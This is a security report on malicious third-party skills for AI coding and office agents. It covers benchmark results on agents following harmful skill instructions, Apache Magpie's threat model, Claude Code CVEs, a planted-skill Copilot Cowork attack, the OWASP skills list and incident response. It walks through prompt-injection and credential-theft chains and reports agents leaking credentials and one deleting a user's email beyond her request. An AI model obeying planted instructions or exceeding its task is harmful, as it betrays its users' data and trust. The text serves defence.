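If a malicious skill gets past the scanner, the model may still refuse to carry out the skill's instructions. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 155 adversarial cases built on 47 ordinary tasks, such as checking invoices or building a web page. The user's request was always harmless, and the attack was in the skill and in files around it, such as helper scripts, notes and stored memories. Each case had its own program that checked the agent's output for the specific unsafe behaviour.

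In one case, the user asked for a web page showing share prices. The skill described a file of login details as information to include with the page. Codex, running GPT-5.5, built the page with the username and password in its code.

Every combination of harness and model behaved unsafely in some cases:

| Harness | Model | Unsafe behaviour | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
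| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% |

The effect of the harness varied by model. GLM-5.1 behaved unsafely in half the cases in Codex but in a third in Claude Code, while MiniMax-M2.7 had nearly the same rate in both. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, but Jin and colleagues ran it only in Claude Code, so the result may be due to the model, the harness or the combination.

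Attacks that gave agents false context, such as a false note that someone had already reviewed a suspicious payment, succeeded most often, in 58.7% of cases on average. Attacks that tampered with the programs the agent ran succeeded in 19.2%. In some of those cases, the model provider's safety filter stopped GPT-5.5 before it finished.

Agents could complete the user's task and still behave unsafely. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved unsafely in 15 of the 62 cases where it fully completed the task, and GLM-5.1 in Codex did so in 30 of 56. In such cases, the user gets the requested result and may have no reason to look further.

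These percentages don't measure the chance that a malicious skill from a registry will succeed, because the researchers designed the cases to expose weaknesses and many relied on altered files outside the skill's instructions. In a sample of 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 behaved unsafely in about 26 on average, but in 15 after the researchers removed the supporting files.

The results also come from an older generation of agents. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 all now have successors. An organisation cannot assume that its current agent has the rate shown in the table, or that the problem is solved in newer models.

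Chen and colleagues ran a smaller test with planted credentials on two models, which have also since been superseded. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the credentials in one of 150 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236. The models faced different sets of attacks, so the figures don't rank them fairly. The results suggest that stealing credentials through an agent can be much harder than misleading it about its task.

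### Adding protection to the agent

Jin and colleagues tried two defences on the sample of 60 cases. The first was written guidance for Codex, running GPT-5.4, to distrust instructions from skills and outside files. Unsafe behaviour fell from 25 cases to 18, but fully completed tasks also fell, from 20 to 15. Repeated runs without the guidance varied by up to four cases, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

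The second defence was a set of rules that blocked dangerous commands in Claude Code running GLM-5.1. The rules blocked eight actions in six cases, but four of those cases still ended in unsafe behaviour. The total number of unsafe cases rose from 19 to 20. Such rules can stop a destructive command, but there is no dangerous command to block when an agent relies on a false note and leaves a fraudulent invoice out of its report.

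## A published threat model for skills: Apache Magpie

Scanners miss some malicious skills and agents follow some of them, so an organisation has to decide which other safeguards to rely on. Apache Magpie, a set of agent skills for people who maintain open-source software, has published an unusually detailed record of these decisions. It relies on code to limit what an agent can reach, and on a person to approve every change the agent makes. An ordinary company can use most of this method, but it cannot trust its users in the same way.

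Magpie is an Apache Software Foundation project. Its skills sort bug reports, review proposed code, prepare releases and handle private reports of security flaws. Maintainers run them on their own computers in a harness such as Claude Code or Codex. According to the project, the agent proposes and the human decides.

Apache Magpie (2026) wrote a threat model in May that covered only its security skills. In October it extended the document to the whole project, using a template from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security initiative, and kept the May version as an appendix. In November a maintainer answered 11 open questions after checking the code.

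Each claim in the document has a tag for its origin: project documentation, a maintainer's confirmation, a cautious assumption, or an inference from the code. Magpie may dismiss a security report only based on documentation or a maintainer's confirmation. Agents help write the document, and the tags prevent readers from mistaking an agent's guess for the project's decision.

### Whom Magpie trusts, and with what

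Magpie fully trusts the operator, the person running the harness, because operators own the machine and approve every change. It also trusts project settings that have passed review and each operator's personal settings. It does not trust people who write e-mails, comments or proposed code.

The AI model falls in between, as a "semi-trusted executor". It usually follows the skill, but it can make mistakes, and text that it reads can steer it. Magpie's defences treat both cases alike, so they don't depend on why an agent is about to run a dangerous command.

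Third-party skills are "trusted as pinned". A project that wants one must record its source and exact version in its own repository, and Magpie fetches only that version. Magpie also keeps a public index of such sources, but the project says that a listing does not guarantee or install anything. The index had no community entries in July 2026, so the arrangement has had little use so far.

### What the agent reads

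Magpie sorts everything its skills and tools read into 12 classes and names who controls each. These are the most useful for other organisations:

| Input | Who controls it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| E-mails and attachments | Any sender | None |
| Bug reports, comments and proposed code | Anyone with access, even on a private site | None |
| Web pages | The page's owner | None |
| Commands and files that the agent writes | The AI model, which any of the inputs above can steer | None |
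| A repository that the operator has opened but not adopted | The repository's owner | None |
| Replies from GitHub and similar services | The service | Genuine, but the content is untrusted |
| Reviewed project settings | The project's maintainers | Full |
| Personal settings | The operator | Full |

In the fourth row, Magpie treats the agent's commands as input to the programs that check them, so those programs have to withstand a hostile command. Many threat models would leave this row out because the commands look like output.

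Text also stays untrusted after the agent has handled it. Suppose someone hides an instruction in an emailed bug report. One skill copies the report into the project's private tracker, and a week later another skill reads it there. A colleague's agent saved the text, but an outsider wrote it, so Magpie requires every skill to treat the tracker's contents as outside material each time it reads them.

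### Boundaries and adversaries

The May version described five trust boundaries for security work, such as the one between the private tracker and the public project. The wider document adds four that apply to every skill:

- **B6** lies between the agent and the enforcement layer, a group of programs that decide whether the agent's commands run. They work outside the sandbox that confines the agent.
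- **B7** is where new code arrives on the operator's machine, through an installation or an update.
- **B8** is where settings influence the agent. They may add to a skill's behaviour but may not weaken its safety rules.
- **B9** lies between Magpie and other AI providers, for example when it asks a second model to review proposed code.

Magpie also adds three adversaries to its earlier five, which ranged from a malicious bug reporter to a careless colleague. P6 is the steered agent, which can write any command and change any file the sandbox lets it change. P7 is a hostile repository, which can contain any file, including in places where Magpie looks for settings. P8 is a compromised source of Magpie or of a third-party skill.

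P8 is a current concern because Magpie doesn't yet require a second person to approve changes to its main branch. People who install it through a plugin marketplace receive that branch, with no signature or hash check. Magpie's design principles promise that every release contains only reviewed code, but the threat model no longer claims that a second person has reviewed it. Magpie lists the gap as an open question and recommends the signed release to anyone who needs to verify what they install.

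### Claims and disclaimers

Magpie makes 36 security claims. For each, it states the conditions under which the claim holds, what a failure would look like and how serious that would be. For example, it claims that an agent cannot read credential files if the operator has installed Magpie's recommended security settings, and it rates a failure of that claim as critical.

Its 17 disclaimers are equally useful, because most of them name a feature that people might mistake for protection. A skill may contain the sentence "never do X", but Magpie does not guarantee that the AI model will follow it. Magpie also does not vouch for the contents of a pinned third-party skill, so whoever adopts the skill has to check them. Under Magpie's threat model, stopping the attacks on ClawHub and skills.sh would therefore have depended on someone reading the skills carefully.

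### One threat from e-mail to defence

Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* gives the example of a security report that asks the agent to paste in the user's Amazon cloud credentials "for context". With the recommended settings, the request would meet these defences:

1. The e-mail comes from an outsider, so Magpie's skills tell the agent to treat it as data. If the importing skill notices an injected instruction, it adds a warning that later sessions will also see. Both measures depend on the AI model taking notice.
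2. Suppose the AI model obeys the e-mail anyway. If it opens the credentials with the harness's own file reader, the harness refuses.
3. If it tries a shell command instead, the sandbox hides the file. On Linux the command reports that no such file exists.
4. If somebody has left a copy of the credentials in the project folder, the agent can read it. The sandbox then blocks connections to any host that isn't on an approved list.
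5. GitHub is on the list, and its command-line tool runs outside the sandbox, so the agent could try to post the credentials there. The harness asks the operator to confirm the usual forms of that command.

The last defence is therefore a person reading a prompt. An organisation can test the earlier defences by planting a fake credential and asking an agent to fetch it.

### Rules in code and rules in prose

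Magpie is open about which rules a program enforces and which ones exist only as text for the AI model to follow:

| Rule | What applies it | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands cannot read private files outside the project | The harness's sandbox | Some named tools run outside it |
| Shell commands connect only to approved hosts | The harness's sandbox | An approved host can still receive stolen data |
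| Risky Git and GitHub commands need a check first | agent-guard, a program that the harness calls before each command | If the check crashes, the command runs |
| Certain changes must come from a fixed catalogue | vetted-ops, a separate program | The agent may be able to alter the catalogue's policy file if it is in the wrong folder |
| Containers get no special access to the machine | container-gateway, a separate program | It does not stop a program from breaking out of a container |
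| Settings cannot weaken the safety rules | The AI model | No program enforces this |
| A skill keeps to its own task | The AI model | No program enforces this |
| An installation of Magpie stops if its pinned Git tag has moved | The agent, following the setup skill | No program enforces this |

The last rule calls for the kind of comparison that was missing in Plugin4Shell. An agent will probably make this comparison when asked, but if it skips the step, the installation goes ahead.

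The harness compares commands with a list of forbidden shell commands, but the same command can be written in many ways, so Magpie calls these lists advisory. They therefore belong closer to the bottom of the table than they might seem to.

Rules enforced in code can also fail. Of the past problems that Magpie reviewed, six involved commands that agent-guard missed, and one let an agent edit the vetted-ops policy. But a programmer can reproduce such a fault, fix it and add a test with more confidence than anyone can for a sentence in a skill.

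### How Magpie handles a report

When someone reports a flaw, a maintainer works through a fixed list of questions and stops at the first one that gives an answer. They ask, among other things, whether Magpie supports the component, whether the attacker would need control of a trusted input, and whether a disclaimer covers the problem. They look for a broken claim only after those questions. If nothing fits, the threat model has a gap and a maintainer has to decide.

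For example, someone might report that Magpie's GitLab tool follows a redirect to another host and sends the user's access token there. Magpie supports the tool, Magpie's threat model includes network attackers, and no disclaimer applies. The behaviour violates a claim about protecting credentials, so the report is valid and critical. A report that a pinned third-party skill contains hostile instructions would probably not be valid, because a disclaimer covers it.

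A badly worded disclaimer could lead Magpie to dismiss real flaws, so the project tested its draft on about 40 past issues and had to narrow five passages. One had listed the project's development tools as unsupported, so Magpie would have closed a report about a test program that reached files outside the sandbox.

This test is sensible, but it covers only problems that somebody had already found. According to the appendix, regular red-team exercises, in which people deliberately attack the system, are still unscheduled.

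### A hostile repository: two flaws in Claude Code

A developer can encounter Magpie's P7 without visiting a registry. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe flaws that let a downloaded repository act before a Claude Code user agreed to trust it.

The flaws involved a project's settings file, not a SKILL.md. Teams share the settings file so that Claude Code behaves the same way for everyone, and anyone who can change the repository can change the file.

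The first flaw, CVE-2025-59536, let the settings approve MCP servers that the repository supplied. Claude Code starts such a server by running a command, and it ran that command while the trust dialog was still on the screen. According to the CVE Program's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the flaw has a severity of 8.7 out of 10 and affects versions before 1.0.111.

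In the second, CVE-2026-21852, the settings could change the address where Claude Code sends its requests. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust prompt, each containing the user's API key, which gives access to a paid Anthropic account. The CVE Program's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) rates the severity at 5.3 and lists the flaw as fixed in version 2.0.65. The harm to a company could be greater than that score suggests, because Donenfeld and Vanunu found that one stolen key could expose files that colleagues had uploaded to the same workspace.

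Neither record listed any known attacks when it was published. Anthropic fixed the first flaw within three weeks of the report and the second within two months. In both cases Claude Code now waits for the user's answer, so much depends on that answer. Donenfeld and Vanunu had earlier found that a repository's commands could run as soon as a user clicked "Yes, proceed", and Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

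Both flaws would probably be out of scope for Magpie, since its threat model leaves faults in the harness to the vendor. That is reasonable for the author of a set of skills, but a company has to include such faults in its own threat model because it bears the loss whoever made the mistake.

### A planted skill: Copilot Cowork

An attacker who can already write to somebody's files can plant a skill among them. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) reports that a speaker from the security company Altered Security demonstrated this at the AltSecCON conference.

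The target was Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work. Microsoft says Cowork keeps a user's own skills in a folder on OneDrive, the company's online file store, and finds them automatically at the start of each conversation. The victim was a fictional finance chief with a skill that summarised newsletters from her private Gmail account.

1. A fake message from the personnel department tricked her into handing over a sign-in code.
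2. The attacker used the code to get into her OneDrive.
3. The attacker replaced the skill's file with one that still summarised the newsletters, but also collected personal data from her e-mail and saved it in a document.
4. The next time she used the skill, Cowork followed the new instructions.
5. The attacker collected the document from her OneDrive.

It contained her home address, a card number and temporary credentials for work. The attacker had never had access to her Gmail account. Cowork did not flag a problem, because it had only saved a file to its user's own storage.

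Heil's account is second-hand and includes the speaker's caveats that the method took much trial and error, that it worked for about two months, and that Microsoft was adding further data protection to Cowork.

An earlier test gives independent support. In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, five lines in an 81-line skill made Cowork send its user a Teams message. When the user opened the message, it leaked links to private files. The attack worked in all five trials. Cowork sent the message without asking for approval because it treated messages to its own user as safe. PromptArmor sells AI risk monitoring, so it benefits from such findings.

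In both cases the attack used an action that needed no approval. The Cowork demonstration also shows a limit to Magpie's trust in personal settings. That trust makes sense only if the operator alone can write to them, and an attacker with a stolen account can write to them too.

### Applying the method to a company

The Apache Software Foundation advises people who deploy software to write a threat model of their whole system, drawing on the threat models of its individual programs. As an invented example, a firm has 300 staff who use coding agents. They have installed 40 different third-party skills, mostly from open registries. The firm has not reviewed the skills or pinned their versions, and updates arrive automatically. The staff's laptops hold credentials for the firm's cloud services and source code.

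The firm begins with what it wants to protect:

- cloud credentials, which give access to live services and customer data
- source-code credentials, with which an attacker could read or alter the firm's product
- keys for AI services, along with any files stored there
- the skills and standing instructions on each laptop, which influence every later session.

Next it lists the points where something less trusted reaches something more trusted, and what protects each point today:

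| What crosses | Who controls it | Present protection |
|---|---|---|
| A new skill or an update (Magpie's B7) | The skill's author | The registry's checks |
| A repository that a developer opens | The repository's owner | The harness's question about trust |
| A web page or bug report that the agent reads | Anyone | The AI model's judgement |
| A command from the agent (B6) | The AI model, possibly steered | Approval prompts, where staff leave them on |
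| Skills and settings that the agent loads (B8) | The employee, and anyone using their account | The account's login |

The adversaries implied by the middle column include dishonest skill authors, criminals who take over an honest author's account, owners of hostile repositories, people who plant instructions in text, and thieves with a stolen staff login. The firm should also add the careless colleague from Magpie's threat model, who switches off a safeguard without meaning harm.

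The firm can then score specific scenarios for likelihood and harm. Here, likelihood runs from 1 (a remote chance within a year) to 5 (almost certain). A harm score of 3 means damage to one person's data or one project, 4 means credentials stolen from one laptop, and 5 means credentials stolen from many laptops.

| Rank | Scenario | Likelihood | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employee installs a look-alike skill that steals credentials | 3 | 4 | 12 |
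| 2 | One of the 40 skills turns malicious through an update or a linked page | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Text in a bug report or web page steers an agent that is using an honest skill | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | A repository runs commands when a developer opens it | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | A thief with a stolen staff login alters that person's skills | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The scores are rough judgements, and the middle three could easily change places. The first scenario ranks first because criminals have already used it on two registries. If skills are malicious at the rate Liu and colleagues confirmed, 40 chosen at random would have about a 6% chance of including a malicious one, and the staff will keep installing more. A malicious update to an existing skill is less likely, but it could reach everyone who uses the skill on the same day.

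Steered agents rank third. Tests show that planted text can steer agents, but there is little evidence of how often outsiders try this on companies. The fourth scenario would rank higher if the firm still ran old versions of Claude Code. In the fifth, the thief already has the employee's files, so altering the skill gives the thief only what the agent can reach beyond those files.

The firm can use the table to compare remedies. Pinning the 40 skills and reviewing each change might reduce the likelihood of the second scenario to 1, which would move it to the bottom. Replacing the long-lived credentials on laptops with short-lived ones would reduce the harm in the first, second and fourth scenarios.

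### Where Magpie's assumptions fail for the firm

Magpie's threat model assumes a competent operator who acts in good faith, which describes most people who maintain a project and care what happens to it. The firm has 300 operators with varied experience, and each can approve an action that puts everybody's systems at risk. Magpie excludes malicious operators, but an employer has to allow for a dishonest employee.

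Magpie also assumes that operators read each proposed change. According to its design principles, a confirmation prompt protects people "only while the human still reads it", so Magpie is meant to ask rarely. The firm's harnesses may ask much more often. If each employee saw 20 prompts a day, there would be 6,000 across the firm, and if staff approved one in 100 without reading it, they would give 60 unread approvals a day.

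Some staff will switch the prompts off. Magpie doesn't support this for skills that make changes, but by its own account nothing detects it while a skill is running. A maintainer who breaks the rule knows about it, but the firm's security team may not know when staff break it.

Even an attentive employee might approve the theft in the two highest-ranked scenarios. Someone who has asked an agent to set up Paperclip expects to see an installation command, and approving it would be enough to start the malware. The Cowork attacks succeeded without any request for approval.

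Magpie's threat model excludes attackers who can already run programs as the operator outside the agent, because a set of skills can do little against them. The firm's most likely serious incident is an attack of this kind, so it needs ways to notice when credentials are stolen and to replace them.

Finally, Magpie leaves the review of third-party skills to whoever adopts them. Nobody at the firm has done this review, so the firm should treat all 40 skills as untrusted, pinned or not, until somebody has read them.

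## The OWASP list of ten skill risks

A company can overlook risks when it writes a threat model, so it helps to compare the model with a general list. OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, hosts one for skills, the Agentic Skills Top 10. The list is useful for finding gaps and for naming risks in contracts and audits, but less useful for judging which risks matter most. Two pages on the project's website also contain unreliable data that could mislead a response team.

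### Which version to cite

OWASP published version 1.0 of the list on 17 August 2026, according to Adversa AI's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* and Mend.io's *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*. Both companies sell security products, and Adversa AI's researchers were among the list's reviewers.

Citations of the list should give the date as well as the version number, because OWASP (2026) labelled its March README "1.0", while its June draft was version 0.5.

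The biggest change since the drafts is to AST05, the fifth of the ten entries. In the June draft of OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), AST05 was "Unsafe Deserialization", a flaw that lets code hidden in a settings file run when a program reads the file. In version 1.0 it is "Untrusted External Instructions", which covers skills like brand-landingpage that send an agent to an outside page. Akto's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, a vendor's summary from July, already used the new title and treated unsafe deserialization as part of AST04. A contract written in June that requires protection against AST05 may therefore refer to a different risk from one written in September.

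### The ten risks and their defences

The titles below are those of version 1.0. The defences come from the June draft and from Adversa AI's account of version 1.0.

| Code | Risk | What it means | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST01 | Malicious Skills | Somebody publishes a skill that is meant to harm its user | Signatures on published skills, and tests of their behaviour before publication and installation |
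| AST02 | Supply Chain Compromise | An attacker delivers harmful content through a registry, an author's account or software that the skill needs | Proof of who published each skill, a public log of registry changes, and fixed hashes for dependencies |
| AST03 | Over-Privileged Skills | A skill has more access than its task requires | Separate, limited credentials for each skill, and permissions that the harness enforces |
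| AST04 | Insecure Metadata | A skill's name, description or declared permissions are false or unsafe | Tests that compare the declarations with the skill's behaviour |
| AST05 | Untrusted External Instructions | A skill tells the agent to follow an outside page, which can change after review | A copy of the page inside the reviewed skill, or a hash that the harness checks at every load |
| AST06 | Weak Isolation | Skills run with the agent's full access to the machine | Containers by default |
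| AST07 | Update Drift | A needed fix never arrives, or an unreviewed update does | Pinning by hash, and human approval of each update |
| AST08 | Poor Scanning | Scanners miss harmful instructions, especially those in plain language | Several kinds of scan, with the results treated as advice |
| AST09 | No Governance | The organisation doesn't know which skills it has and cannot approve or withdraw them | An inventory, an approval process, logs and a way to revoke skills |
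| AST10 | Cross-Platform Reuse | A skill loses its warnings or permission limits when it moves to another product | A new review for each product, and a common format for security information |

Some of these defences depend on the registries. A signature shows which key signed a skill and that the skill hasn't changed since, but not that it is safe. The account behind most of ClawHub's malicious uploads on 31 January could have signed all of them. Signing helps against a dishonest author only if the registry also checks who its publishers are and can withdraw their keys.

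OWASP has also proposed a common header for skills, the Universal Skill Format. Skill authors would use it to declare which files a skill may read or change and which web domains it may contact. The example in the proposal forbids changes to AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, where a skill's changes can keep affecting the agent after the skill is removed. These declarations restrict a skill only if the harness enforces them.

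The drafts also misdescribe the formats in use. OWASP's README lists skill.json as the format for Claude Code and manifest.json for Codex, although both products support SKILL.md. A common format therefore exists, contrary to the June draft's reasoning for AST10. The AST10 risk remains because products can treat the same file differently, as they do with the "allowed-tools" field.

### Finding gaps in a threat model

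A team can match each scenario in its threat model to the list and then look at the entries left over. For the invented firm with 300 staff and 40 unreviewed skills, the closest matches would be:

| The firm's scenario | Closest entries |
|---|---|
| An employee installs a look-alike skill that steals credentials | AST01, AST04 |
| A skill turns malicious through an update or a linked page | AST05, AST07 |
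| Planted text steers an agent that is using an honest skill | AST03 |
| A repository runs commands when a developer opens it | AST02 |
| A thief with a stolen login alters an employee's skills | AST07 |

AST06, AST08, AST09 and AST10 have no match. For AST06, the firm has not recorded which laptops run agents in a sandbox. For AST08, its only protection against a bad new skill is the registry's checks, which may miss it. For AST09, OWASP gives the example of an employee who leaves while a skill they installed keeps running with their credentials, and the firm should add this scenario to its threat model. For AST10, the firm should find out whether its harnesses require approval for the same actions.

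The comparison also shows that the list has no entry for a dishonest employee, whom the firm has to consider. A general list also can't show which laptops hold customer data or which credentials would do the most damage if someone stole them.

### Using the codes in contracts and audits

Security products already use the codes. Xygeni's *Skill / agent instruction surface*, which describes a scanner warning, links harmful text in a skill to AST01 and AST05. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Skills Top 10* turns an edition of the list into 10 risks and 26 controls for assessments.

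A code is too vague to be a contract requirement by itself. A supplier could claim to "address AST07" because it scans skills every few hours, while the customer expects it to block unapproved updates. A clear clause would state the requirement and use the code only as a label:

> The supplier will install only skill versions that the customer has approved, will check the hash of every downloaded file, and will not apply updates automatically (OWASP AST07, version of 17 August 2026).

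An auditor could then ask for the approved hashes and compare them with the files on a sample of machines. For AST09, the auditor could ask for the inventory, which in OWASP's draft includes each skill's version, hash, installation date, installer and last scan result.

Some entries also need evidence that monitoring cannot provide. Agent Threat Rules, a set of detection rules from outside OWASP, treats AST07, AST08 and AST10 as out of scope for detection while an agent runs, according to OWASP's *Threat Intelligence*. Buyers therefore have reason to question any monitoring product that claims to cover all ten risks. Mend.io, which sells tools for managing software dependencies, says its own products do not cover the full list.

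Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, also has a list of skill risks with its own codes, in which excessive permissions are SKILL04 and supply-chain manipulation is SKILL05. More than one list is in use, so a contract that cites a code should also name the list it comes from.

### How the list relates to other frameworks

In December 2025, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released a broader list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI01 to ASI10). It covers how agents behave, while the skills list covers the packages people install. If a malicious bug report steers an agent, the problem is ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack. If the agent can then delete a database because its skill has unnecessary access, AST03 also applies.

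The skills list is most closely linked to ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, in the broader list. According to Adversa AI, version 1.0 of the skills list connects seven of its ten entries to ASI04, so a team that already uses the broader list can treat the skills list mainly as a detailed version of that entry.

Version 1.0 also links to OWASP's list for MCP, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The June draft doesn't link to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, and neither Adversa AI nor Mend.io mentions any such links in version 1.0. Teams that record threats in ATLAS terms may have to link the risks to ATLAS themselves.

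### Which entries rest on real attacks

The evidence is strongest for AST01, AST02 and AST04. In the ClawHub campaign, attackers used a poorly protected registry to distribute malicious skills under trusted names. AST10 also has some support, because Snyk found the same attackers publishing on both ClawHub and skills.sh.

The malicious update on skills.sh in July is better evidence for AST07 than the examples in the June draft, which mostly concern late fixes to harnesses (OpenClaw and Claude Code) rather than to skills.

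The evidence for AST05 comes mainly from AIR's brand-landingpage experiment. AIR's chief technology officer, Niv Hoffman, is one of the OWASP project's leaders. That is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, but it doesn't make the entry wrong, since anyone can see how such a skill works.

OWASP's examples for AST03 and AST06 are more often accidents and weaknesses than attacks through skills. One example for AST03 is an OpenClaw agent that deleted large amounts of a Meta researcher's e-mail after she asked it only to review her inbox. For AST06, OWASP cites more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach from the internet, though this figure does not measure how many were compromised.

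AST08 and AST09 describe missing defences, so their support comes from tests and surveys. The June draft cites some of this evidence carelessly. It gives 13.4% as the share of skills with critical issues that pattern matching missed, but in Snyk's audit 13.4% was the share of all skills that had a critical flaw. It also credits NVIDIA's SkillSpector with finding vulnerabilities in 26.1% of skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* reported the same percentage, so both figures may come from one study.

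### Overlaps and the severity ranking

One attack can involve six of the ten risks. The Paperclip copies on skills.sh were malicious (AST01), came through a registry (AST02), used a borrowed identity (AST04), ran with the user's access (AST06), changed after publication (AST07) and stayed listed despite automated review (AST08). A company that counts incidents by code would record this attack six times. It would do better to record AST01 as the cause and the others as conditions that helped the attack succeed.

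The risks overlap because the list mixes attacks with missing defences. Li and colleagues group threats by the stage at which they arise, from writing a skill to running it, which reduces the overlap.

In the June draft, OWASP rated the first two entries critical, the next four high and the last four medium, without showing how it reached these ratings. Version 1.0 has no ratings. According to Adversa AI, the numbering in this version follows a skill's path from author to user, and OWASP is waiting for AIVSS, a scoring system due at the end of 2026.

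Removing the ratings was sensible, because severity depends on where a skill runs. Weak isolation is serious on a developer's laptop that holds cloud keys, but less so on the Claude API, where skills already run in a sealed container. The draft rated update drift only "medium", yet the invented firm ranked a malicious update second among its risks.

Adversa AI proposes a different order, starting with an inventory, isolation and limited credentials. It examined nine public coding-agent incidents from between June 2025 and July 2026 and found that none involved a malicious skill. In all nine, legitimate tools had too much access and too little containment.

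This is a good argument for limiting access, which reduces the harm from both accidents and attacks, but it is weaker evidence that malicious skills cause little harm. People notice a deleted database at once, but they may never trace a stolen key to a skill. Zenity also disclosed the Paperclip campaign in August, after the period that Adversa AI examined.

### What official bodies have said

Two official response teams, ThaiCERT and CERT-EU, have reported on malicious skills directly, but both were passing on other researchers' findings.

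Other official work concerns agents in general. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for public comments on the security of AI agents, and the comment period closed on 9 March. In May, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises the guidance, which advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks, give agents as little access as possible, keep people in charge and limit how far damage can spread. All of these measures would help against a malicious skill, but the summary includes no procedure for vetting one.

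### Errors that could mislead responders

OWASP's *Case Studies* page gives two SHA-256 file hashes for the ClawHub campaign that look like placeholders. Neither has the 64 characters of a real SHA-256 hash, both consist mostly of the sequence 1234567890, and the second is the first with "a1" moved from the beginning to the end. A search for them will find nothing on any machine, so a response team could wrongly conclude that an infected laptop is clean.

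The dates are also wrong. According to the case-studies page, researchers discovered the campaign on 22 January and registries had removed every malicious skill by 28 January. But OWASP dates the start to 27–29 January in the project's own README, and Antiy CERT's date for the first skill fits that range. Attackers uploaded another 386 skills on 31 January, and a team that searched its logs only for 22–28 January would miss them.

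The page's list of network traces includes a domain containing "clawhavoc". Koi gave the campaign that name in its report of 1 February, so the domain is doubtful too. But the server address on the page, 91.92.242.30, matches other reports.

These errors were still on the page in July 2026, though OWASP may have corrected them since. The page also gives figures for victims and financial losses without naming a source, so they are not safe to rely on.

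The threat intelligence page has similar problems. It names criminal groups without citing evidence and still contains the placeholder "Loading real actor data". It also lists 1,567 of 4,247 scanned skills (36.9%) as malicious. Snyk found almost exactly that share of skills to be flawed, so the page's figure may be for flawed skills rather than malicious ones.

Responders should therefore take hashes and dates from the original research by Koi and Antiy CERT. Sources also give different CVE numbers for ClawJacked, a flaw that let a malicious website take control of OpenClaw on a visitor's computer. OWASP's drafts list it as CVE-2026-28363, while Adversa AI lists it as CVE-2026-32025. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.25, so responders can check the installed version instead of relying on either number.

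## Responding to a compromised skill

Before deleting a malicious skill, the response team should isolate the affected machines, save the skill's folder and the agent's session records, and replace any credentials the attacker could have taken. The folder and records may be the only evidence of what the skill did, and an attacker who already has the user's credentials no longer needs the skill.

### What the published guidance covers

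The standard American guidance is the third revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It sets out what a team should achieve, such as judging an incident's scale and preserving evidence, but leaves out detailed instructions because these change too often and vary too much between technologies.

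OWASP's June draft includes a six-item checklist for responding to a confirmed malicious skill. The items are to isolate affected agents, revoke credentials, check whether the attacker has reached other systems, notify the registry, update detection rules and review how the organisation approved the skill. The checklist has no item for saving evidence or undoing the skill's changes, although some changes survive uninstalling, according to the same draft.

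OWASP also has a separate incident playbook, still numbered version 0.0.0. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) summarises the OWASP playbook's response times and team roles. *When the Playbook Breaks*, by Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues at Deloitte Italy (2026), covers logging and investigation. Both firms sell advice on incident response. Their guides deal mainly with chatbots and other AI systems that a company runs itself, so some of their remedies, such as returning to an earlier model, would do little about a malicious skill on a laptop.

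The closest match is the advice from Zenity Labs on the July campaign, but it gives no order for replacing credentials. The playbook below combines these sources and fills the gaps by inference:

| Step | What the sources support | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess the alert | Confirming the incident and setting its urgency (Nelson and colleagues, OWASP) | Which alerts deserve most trust |
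| 2. Decide whether the skill was installed, loaded or run | Separating exposure from compromise (Zenity Labs) | The middle category, "loaded" |
| 3. Find every copy | Searching by source and hash (Zenity Labs) | Searching for distinctive text as well |
| 4. Isolate machines and agents | The step itself (Nelson and colleagues, OWASP) | Including agents that run elsewhere |
| 5. Save evidence | Saving memory before clearing it (RockCyber) | The full list of files |
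| 6. Revoke credentials | The step itself (Zenity Labs, OWASP) | The order, and using a clean machine |
| 7. Remove persistence | The step itself (Nelson and colleagues) and some of the files to check (OWASP) | Checking shared projects and old sessions |
| 8. Rebuild machines | Rebuilding and checking backups (Nelson and colleagues) | Which machines to rebuild |
| 9. Restore approved skills | Using clean versions (Nelson and colleagues) | Checking each copy by hash |

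Isolation, evidence collection and credential revocation should happen at the same time, with different people responsible for each. A team that waits for a complete investigation before revoking credentials gives the attacker hours to use them.

### How a skill incident differs from ordinary malware

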